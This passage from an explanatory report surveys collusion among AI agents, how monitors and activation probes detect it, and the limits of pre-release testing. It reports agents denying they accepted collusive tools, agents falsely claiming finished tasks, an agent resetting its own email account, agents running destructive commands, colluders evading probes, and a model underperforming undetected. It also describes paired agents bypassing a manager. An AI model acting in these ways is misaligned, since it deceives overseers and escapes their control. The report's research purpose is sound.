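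Ten of the twelve models in the main experiment accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every standard offer. One model's refusal could also keep other models from forming alliances. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints but chose Claude as its partner 97% of the time, so only 3% of its attempted alliances formed.

Changing the wording of the offer had a large effect. The neutral version still described the access as private and exclusive but did not mention unfairness.

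| Acceptance of the private channel | Described as unfair | Neutral wording | Ethical concerns raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 81% |

Claude would therefore have passed a test that always labels the tool unfair, although it accepted the same tool without the label. Claude also refused fair tools that were open to every player, so its refusals don't show that it was objecting to unfairness. Claude and Qwen2.5-72B didn't simply accept everything in neutral wording, since they took harmless tools at most 37% of the time.

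Still, accepting the neutral offer is weak evidence that an agent is willing to collude, because the offer came from the game's designer and the agent could reasonably treat a private chat as part of the game. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the designer from the standard offer, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the channel fell from 100% to 52%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 100% to zero.

The agents' use of the channel is better evidence. In bluffing games among four small open models, partners with a private channel challenged other players' claims 31% of the time, compared with 98% without it. About 74% of their messages included a pact not to challenge each other. Their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points a game, while the other players' average fell from 3.9 to 3.1. The larger models did not play these games, so it isn't known what Claude or GPT-4.1 would have done with the tool.

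Some newer models also responded to the wording of the offer. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 accepted every neutral offer of a private channel when the prompt didn't mention an evaluator. When the offer described the channel as unfair, Opus 5 still accepted every time, Sonnet 5 never accepted, and the two OpenAI models accepted in 10% of cases or fewer.

Asking agents afterwards whether they had accepted a tool was unreliable. When an observer could see only the agent's own report, Sonnet 5 always denied accepting collusive tools, but it usually denied accepting fair ones too. The two OpenAI models sometimes denied accepting collusive tools and never denied accepting fair ones, though only 13 cases involved fair tools. Opus 5 never lied about accepting a tool. An auditor should therefore rely on the system's record of the decision instead of the agent's account.

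### How a probe works

A language model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes and produces text. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a pattern in them. To train one to detect collusion, researchers collect activations from agents that are colluding and agents that are not, then fit a weight to each number so that the weighted sum tends to be higher for the colluders.

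Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, recorded activations from three of the model's middle layers at the last token of each public message, then averaged the probe scores from the three layers. A monitor then has to combine the scores of all the agents, for instance by taking the highest. Rose and colleagues found that no single way of combining them worked best on every task, partly because the monitor doesn't know how many agents are colluding.

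Researchers usually report a probe's performance as its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random case of collusion higher than a random honest case. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1.

Agents can in principle hide messages in ordinary text, so a monitor that reads only their conversation can miss collusion. Rose and colleagues trained probes on committee discussions and tested them on a blackjack game in which colluders signalled covertly. Their best method scored 0.99 to 1.00 on each of four open models. Claude Sonnet, reading the transcripts with examples from the committee task, caught only 11 of 20 collusive runs.

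### Three reasons the scores were too good

Mohsin and Rahman tested these results with a stricter version of the committee task, using agents based on Qwen3-14B. Three to eight agents discuss two options for four rounds and then vote. The evidence supports one option, and colluders receive private instructions to steer the group towards the other.

A detector that scores a discussion after the vote can use the votes to determine whether collusion succeeded. Mohsin and Rahman counted an attempt as successful only if every colluder voted for the wrong option. A rule based only on whether anyone voted for the wrong option had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote, but detected nothing before it. The AUROC of two language-model judges was 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it.

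The more serious problem is that every colluder in the earlier tests had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could do well by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction, along with a note saying they had decided not to follow it. A probe trained by the published method could not tell these decliners from colluders, scoring 0.46. The researchers also rebuilt another published type of detector, which flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of decliners.

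A new probe, trained with decliners among its honest examples, separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.00, but it relied mostly on the text in the agents' instructions. When the researchers removed the brief, the note and the private messages and scored the same public messages again, the AUROC fell to 0.61. Removing that text also gave the probe unfamiliar input, which may explain part of the fall. On a code-review task and with two larger models, the AUROC after removal was higher, between 0.75 and 0.80.

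The third problem is that the new probe had access to the brief, which the public conversation did not contain, and this explains most of its advantage over a monitor that reads text. For the text monitor, Mohsin and Rahman labelled the position that each agent took in each round and trained a classifier on those labels. The classifier caught only 5% of attempts when they allowed false alarms in 1% of honest discussions, while the probe caught 86%. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the wrong option in public before the vote, so a text monitor had little to find. These silent attempts usually failed, and they made up only 19% of the successful ones.

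### Detecting the decision to collude

Mohsin and Rahman tested whether a probe can detect the decision itself. They gave every agent the brief and let each choose whether to join, so a probe trained to separate those that joined from those that refused couldn't rely on the brief being present. The probe distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.73 after the researchers removed the brief, so the activations contain some information about the decision.

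It is still a poor alarm. The best version caught 45% of collusion attempts while raising false alarms in 1% of honest discussions. If one discussion in 1,000 involved collusion, only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. Its worst mistakes were flagging agents that coordinated honestly in private, and the language-model judge in *Colosseum* may make the same mistake.

Probes may be more useful when a collusive goal comes from training. Mohsin and Rahman trained such a goal into some agents' weights and left it out of every prompt. The probe trained with decliners separated these agents from agents trained on honest replies, with an AUROC of 0.995. But at its old alarm threshold, it also flagged 21% of the runs with agents trained on honest replies. An operator would have to reset the threshold, and the probe may have been detecting some effect of the training other than the collusive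 goal.

The pattern the probe detects seems to play a part in collusion. When the researchers erased it from the colluders' activations as they wrote, the share of collusion attempts that succeeded fell from 41% to 26%. Erasing a random pattern did not reduce it.

### What each measure catches and misses

Most of these tests used agents instructed to collude, but the pricing agents and the agents that stopped checking each other's work had no such instructions. Mohsin and Rahman ran their probe on transcripts from the peer-verification game, and it did no better than chance. A classifier that counted words scored 0.89 because the agents discussed what they were doing in the open channel. In one environment studied by Rose and colleagues, agents also colluded without instructions but put this into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. Their probes, trained on instructed collusion, carried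 over only partly to environments of this kind.

| Kind of collusion | Scores for actions | Judge of messages | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed in messages and carried out | Catch it if the team loses or outsiders do worse than they could | Catches it if it can read the channel | Catches most instructed cases |
| Planned but not carried out | Miss it | Catches it, but may also flag teamwork | Catches many instructed cases |
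| Carried out without incriminating messages | Catch it if the cost shows in the payoffs | Misses it | Catches many instructed cases, but uninstructed ones only partly |
| Better share for the coalition, no loss to the team | Can miss it | Catches it only if the agents discuss it | Not tested separately |
| Separate decisions to relax a rule | Catch it only if bad work gets through | Misses it unless the agents write about it | At chance in the peer-verification game, which includes such cases |

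Each measure also needs different access. To score actions, an auditor must know the payoffs and, for coalition advantage, which agents to suspect. A judge needs the agents' messages, including any private ones. A probe needs the model's activations, which a company that uses a closed model through an API can't see. Colluders can also try to evade a probe. In a test by Mohsin and Rahman, telling agents about the monitor and asking colluders to evade it reduced the share of attempts it caught from 87% to 55%, although resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss.

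An operator with enough access could use all three measures, but would have to deal with the false alarms from each. When two shops' simple learning algorithms reach high prices by trial and error, the only possible evidence of collusion is in their prices and profits, because there are no messages to judge and no language model to probe.

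## What testing before deployment can show about groups of agents

Scores, judges and probes help an auditor decide whether a group of agents colluded in a particular run, but a developer has to predict what a model's agents will do after release, with unfamiliar partners and tools. Testing before release can reveal many faults but is much worse at ruling one out, especially a fault that appears only in groups.

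### Games with unfamiliar partners

Agents that cooperate with copies of themselves may fail to cooperate with other agents, as some separately trained agents did when they had to choose a concert. Melting Pot, an older benchmark for agents trained by reinforcement learning, tests for this by separating a game's rules from the other players, so an evaluator can put the same agent into many games with players it has never encountered.

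Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report on a 2024 contest that applied this design to language-model agents. Concordia is a simulator in which agents act in a written story and a game master decides what happens after each action. The contest had five settings:

- contestants on a reality show play games such as the prisoner's dilemma;
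- friends with different tastes choose a pub;
- merchants haggle over fruit;
- workers decide whether to strike;
- two villages negotiate a defence against raiders.

Each setting came in two forms. In the resident form, copies of the tested agent made up most of the group, so the evaluators could see whether the copies kept cooperating when a few players behaved differently. In the visitor form, the tested agent was in the minority and had to work out how the others behaved. The score depended on how many players in the group cooperated.

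Twenty-five teams entered. Every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, and the teams wrote only the code around it, such as its memory and prompts. They could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers then tested the agents on 14 new ones. The average agent scored 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five agents clearly beat a baseline called the rational agent.

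Gemma 2 is now old, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The more lasting result is that several teams reported markedly higher scores for their agents on the public scenarios than on the new ones. Smith and colleagues suspect that the teams had fitted their agents to the scenarios they could see. A developer that tests its agents only in games it also used for practice would overestimate them in the same way.

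Smith and colleagues also labelled each setting in advance with the skills it should require. Agents scored between ten and twenty percentage points lower where the labels included persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. But every setting except haggling had the persuasion label, and only the pub setting had the coordination label, so it is hard to tell whether the agents lacked a skill or the setting was difficult.

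A high score in such a contest wouldn't show that an agent avoids collusion, and might even be a reason for concern. A visitor that quickly adopts the group's habits would do the same in a market where the other sellers keep prices high. The striking workers are a milder case, since they gain by acting together at their boss's expense and the contest counts this as cooperation. Many people would agree, but that judgement is made by whoever writes the scenario. The organisers included some background players who offered no opportunity to cooperate. This tests whether an agent protects itself from bad partners, but not whether it refuses to cooperate at the expense of outsiders.

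### Simulations of a shared resource

GovSim, a simulation from 2024, tests whether language-model agents cooperate over a shared resource, such as the fish in a lake. Suppose five agents fish a lake that starts at its limit of 100 tonnes, and the fish left after each month's catch double, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, 50 remain and grow back to 100, so they can fish indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 after one month and 40 after two, and in the third month there isn't enough for everyone to take 12. If one agent takes 12 while the others take 10, it gains 2 tonnes and reduces the next month's stock by 4.

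An evaluator can count how many months the fish stock lasts, which shows whether the agents foresee the delayed harm from overfishing and hold each other to a limit. If the agents also sell their fish in the same town, an agreement to take 5 tonnes each protects the stock just as well, but the town pays more for fish. A score based on the stock alone would rate a cartel as highly as a group of careful fishers.

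To test for collusion, a developer would have to include the buyers' payoffs and check whether the agents limit their catch to what the lake can sustain or to what earns them the most. The river game in which Zeng and Rudzicz offered agents secret tools comes closer to such a test, because some players can gain at the others' expense.

### Two weeks with real tools

Simulated games leave out most of what agents can do on a real computer. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents their own virtual machines, email accounts, lasting memory and permission to run any command. The agents shared Discord chat servers with their owners and, in some cases, with other people and agents. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

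Testers found at least ten serious security breaches. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. In some failures, agents passed unsafe practices and a libellous claim to one another. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed that it hadn't, so an evaluator who relied on the agents' reports would have missed the failure.

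One researcher asked someone else's agent, called Ash, to keep a made-up password secret. After Ash revealed that the secret existed, the researcher asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, but after she pressed it and twice approved what it called "the nuclear option", it reset its email account. It lost access to its own mail and did not properly check that the secret was gone. A scripted scenario would probably not include this sequence, and the main strength of a live trial is that it can reveal such surprises.

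Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often agents fail. They argue that one counterexample is enough to show that a system is vulnerable, but that showing it is robust takes far more evidence. They also ignored the security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents. That advice warns against giving untrusted people access to an agent's chat, so an owner who followed it might see fewer breaches.

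The trial is weaker evidence of how agents behave with one another. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used the scheduling tools that would have let them act on their own. Six agents that mostly wait for instructions have few opportunities to develop the habits that appeared among hundreds of agents on OpenAI's message board.

### What developers test before release

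Developers publish their safety tests in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. In August 2026, Anderson looked in these cards for tests of groups of agents and found almost none. He lists only Vending-Bench Arena (the vending-machine competition) and some basic tests of multi-agent capability in the card for Claude Opus 5.

Anderson's list misses at least one other capability test. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that a group of agents scored 86.57% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, compared with 83.73% for a single agent. That result shows only that a group can search slightly better than one agent, so it doesn't weaken his complaint about safety. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) introduces a model with "multi-agent capabilities" and sorts its tests of safety-relevant behaviour under malicious use and loss of control. If Anderson's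 survey is right, developers who build models to work in groups don't yet routinely test how those models behave in them.

The Hugging Face incident has changed some of the testing. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI described a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. The test reproduces the situation that led the first agent to ask for help on the message board. It does not show whether a model that stays within its limits when stuck would still do so after hundreds of other agents had posted a way around them.

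OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is useful because it is based on real work instead of invented scenarios. But the flags cover misbehaviour in general, so the lower total does not show that Astra colludes less often.

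Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training and how one of them related to the Hugging Face incident. These details matter for the same reason as the new scenarios in the Concordia contest. If a developer trains a model on situations resembling the incident and then tests it on similar ones, a good score may not carry over to new kinds of failure. OpenAI added that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

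Incidents have also made developers less confident in their overall judgement. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Behaviour that the tests were not meant to measure was therefore more informative than some of the scores.

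### Two safe agents that become unsafe together

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that testing each agent on its own, even carefully, is not enough to show that a group of agents will be corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct them or switch them off.

In the paper's example, a company is considering two advertising campaigns, each controlled by one agent. An agent can launch its campaign without permission, scrap it, or wait for the marketing manager's decision. Both agents want the company to profit. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the profit is 0.4 times what the first would earn alone plus 0.6 times what the second would earn alone. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes picks a worse option.

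The table shows the profit that each agent expects, with agent 1's estimate first.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If either agent scraps its campaign, the other expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it waits. A developer that tested each agent alone would therefore pass both.

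If agent 2 launches, though, agent 1 expects −0.18 from waiting and −0.10 from launching. Waiting would let the manager run only the second campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money, and launching its own campaign prevents that. Agent 2 reasons the same way, so both launch without asking. This is the only equilibrium in which neither agent chooses at random.

In the example, each agent prefers waiting by only 0.01 when alone, but the general condition that Agrawal and colleagues derive shows that the problem doesn't require such a small margin. With this manager, an agent waits only if the profit it expects to add is no more than half the variance of that profit. When agent 1 is alone, it expects to add 0.48, and half the variance is 0.5. Once agent 2 has launched, agent 1 expects to add 0.384 by launching too, and half the variance is 0.16, so it launches. By the same condition, both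 agents launching is an equilibrium whenever each expects its own campaign to earn between 0.3 and 0.5 and the other campaign to lose the same amount.

The problem disappears if total profit is just the sum of the two campaigns' profits, because each agent's contribution then doesn't depend on what the other does. But an extra profit of 0.15 from running both campaigns is enough to bring the problem back. An agent that expects its own campaign to earn 0.40 would wait if it were alone, but once the other has launched, it expects to add 0.55 and launches too.

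These agents calculate expected profit, know each other's beliefs, decide at the same moment and can't talk. A language model trained to ask for permission might ask regardless of what it expected the other agent to do. The example also depends on the manager making mistakes, since an agent would lose nothing by deferring to a manager who always chose correctly. The result shows that a developer can't infer how a pair will behave from tests of each agent alone, even perfect ones, but given these assumptions it doesn't predict that real pairs of agents will ignore their overseers.

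Testing the pair together may not be enough either. An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues describes two countries whose agents respond to a cyber threat. Each agent gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act immediately. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each agent therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do. The same two agents could wait in every test and then act in a real crisis if each has come to expect the other to act.

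### How many clean runs a developer needs

If a developer runs a group of agents ten times independently and sees no collusion, the developer can rule out only collusion rates above about 26% per run, at 95% confidence. When the true rate is p, the chance of ten runs without collusion is (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 26%. In general, n runs without collusion leave open a rate of up to 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large.

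| Clean runs | Highest rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that fewer than 1 run in 1,000 ends in collusion therefore takes about 3,000 runs if none of them end in collusion, and about 4,700 if one does. Interpreting a result such as Astra's 0% likewise requires knowing how many times OpenAI ran the test. Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high in practice, because a company that starts 10,000 groups a day would have about ten that collude.

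Agents in the same run don't count as separate tests. Suppose the developer observes 3,000 agents in 100 groups of 30 copies. If the copies in a group always behave alike, the developer has only 100 independent observations and can't rule out a rate of 3%. If they behave alike only some of the time, the developer can estimate the number of independent observations with a standard approximation, dividing the number of agents by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the group size and r is the correlation between members of a group. With m = 30 and r = 0.1, the 3,000 agents count as about 770 independent observations, and the highest rate the developer can't rule out is about 0.4%.

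Separate runs may be related too, since runs that share a model, instructions and starting expectations may all miss the same cause of failure. A developer could complete 3,000 runs without a failure and still release agents that fail together, if none of the runs tested the kind of harmful text in a shared environment that Anderson worries about. Repeating one scenario more times would not help, so some of the tests have to use different scenarios.

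The runs also have to be long enough. In the peer-verification game, joint acceptance never appeared in the first episode, so a developer that stopped there could have concluded from 3,000 clean runs that the agents were safe. Similarly, a test with five agents can't show what 1,200 would do.

All these calculations depend on the test cases resembling what the agents will meet after release. In an open environment, nobody can draw a representative sample of an agent's future partners. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks, according to Shapira and colleagues. Many of the agents a new model will meet may run on models that other companies haven't built yet.

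### When the model notices the test

A developer also learns little from a clean run if the model behaved well because it recognised the test. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how a task will be graded, rewarded or monitored, instead of only doing the task. It uses "oversight gaming" for acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test is supposed to measure.

OpenAI measures metagaming from models' written reasoning, so it can count only the cases that a model puts into words. It also found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI says this happened mostly when it told the model to hide, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions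 less often overall than its predecessor. Still, a fall in written metagaming could mean that a model is thinking less about the test or just writing less about it.

Agents that notice they are being tested don't always behave better, as the Hugging Face attack and the vending-machine simulations showed. A developer therefore can't correct the result of a collusion test by assuming that the true rate of collusion is higher than the measured one.

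If a developer knew which runs the model had recognised as tests, it could exclude them. Excluding half of 3,000 runs without collusion would double the highest collusion rate still possible, from 0.1% to 0.2%. In practice, the developer can identify only the runs in which the model mentioned the test. Starting from real tasks, as OpenAI did with its coding simulation, should make tests harder to recognise, but single-agent tasks would have to be turned into group tasks before they could reveal collusion.

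Monitoring after release avoids part of the problem because the users and partners are real. OpenAI now looks for signs of misalignment in all of Astra's external work that involves tools. However, a monitor that reads each agent's work separately can miss a harmful task split among several agents, as in the espionage campaign, and every current monitoring scheme Anderson knows of reads the work separately. To find collusion, a monitor would have to compare what several agents did, including agents belonging to different companies.

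### What a safety argument about collusion would have to show

Developers in some industries have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose a company wants 50 agents to write code and approve each other's changes. A safety case that covers collusion would have to begin by defining it, perhaps as two agents approving each other's changes without reading them. The company couldn't test a broader claim that the agents never collude, because it wants them to cooperate on almost everything else.

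The company could then argue that its agents are unable to collude, but this is hard to support, because an agent that can divide up work and keep agreements can use the same abilities to exchange approvals. The company can remove some opportunities, for instance by assigning reviewers at random, but it would have to show that the agents have no other channel. That is difficult, as shown by the agents that turned a software store into a message board.

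The more promising argument is that collusion is rare and that a monitor catches most of it. If fewer than 1 run in 1,000 ends in collusion and the monitor catches 80% of cases, fewer than 1 run in 5,000 should end in unnoticed collusion. But the 80% has to be measured on the kind of collusion the company expects. A monitor tested only on agents instructed to collude may catch a smaller share. One that runs on the same model as the agents may catch none, and the rate of unnoticed collusion could then be close to 1 run in 1,000.

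A safety case must also cover agents that behave well almost everywhere. Anderson argues that a case would fail if it relied on evidence that current models have no consistent hidden goals. Fifty agents could still begin exchanging approvals because a deadline made honest review impossible, even if none of them had wanted to beforehand. He credits Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with acknowledging this kind of failure, but thinks it underestimates the chance that many agents will fail together. The company would therefore need to test its reviewers with impossible deadlines, missing files and colleagues that have already started approving unread work.

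The evidence would apply only to the group the company tested. If the company replaced the model, gave the agents longer memories or connected them to another firm's agents, it would have to repeat the relevant tests. A company that controls all 50 agents can do this before each change, but the developer of a shopping agent can't, because it doesn't decide which sellers' agents its agent will meet. Some of the evidence would then have to come from the marketplace operator, which can see all the agents that trade there and suspend them.
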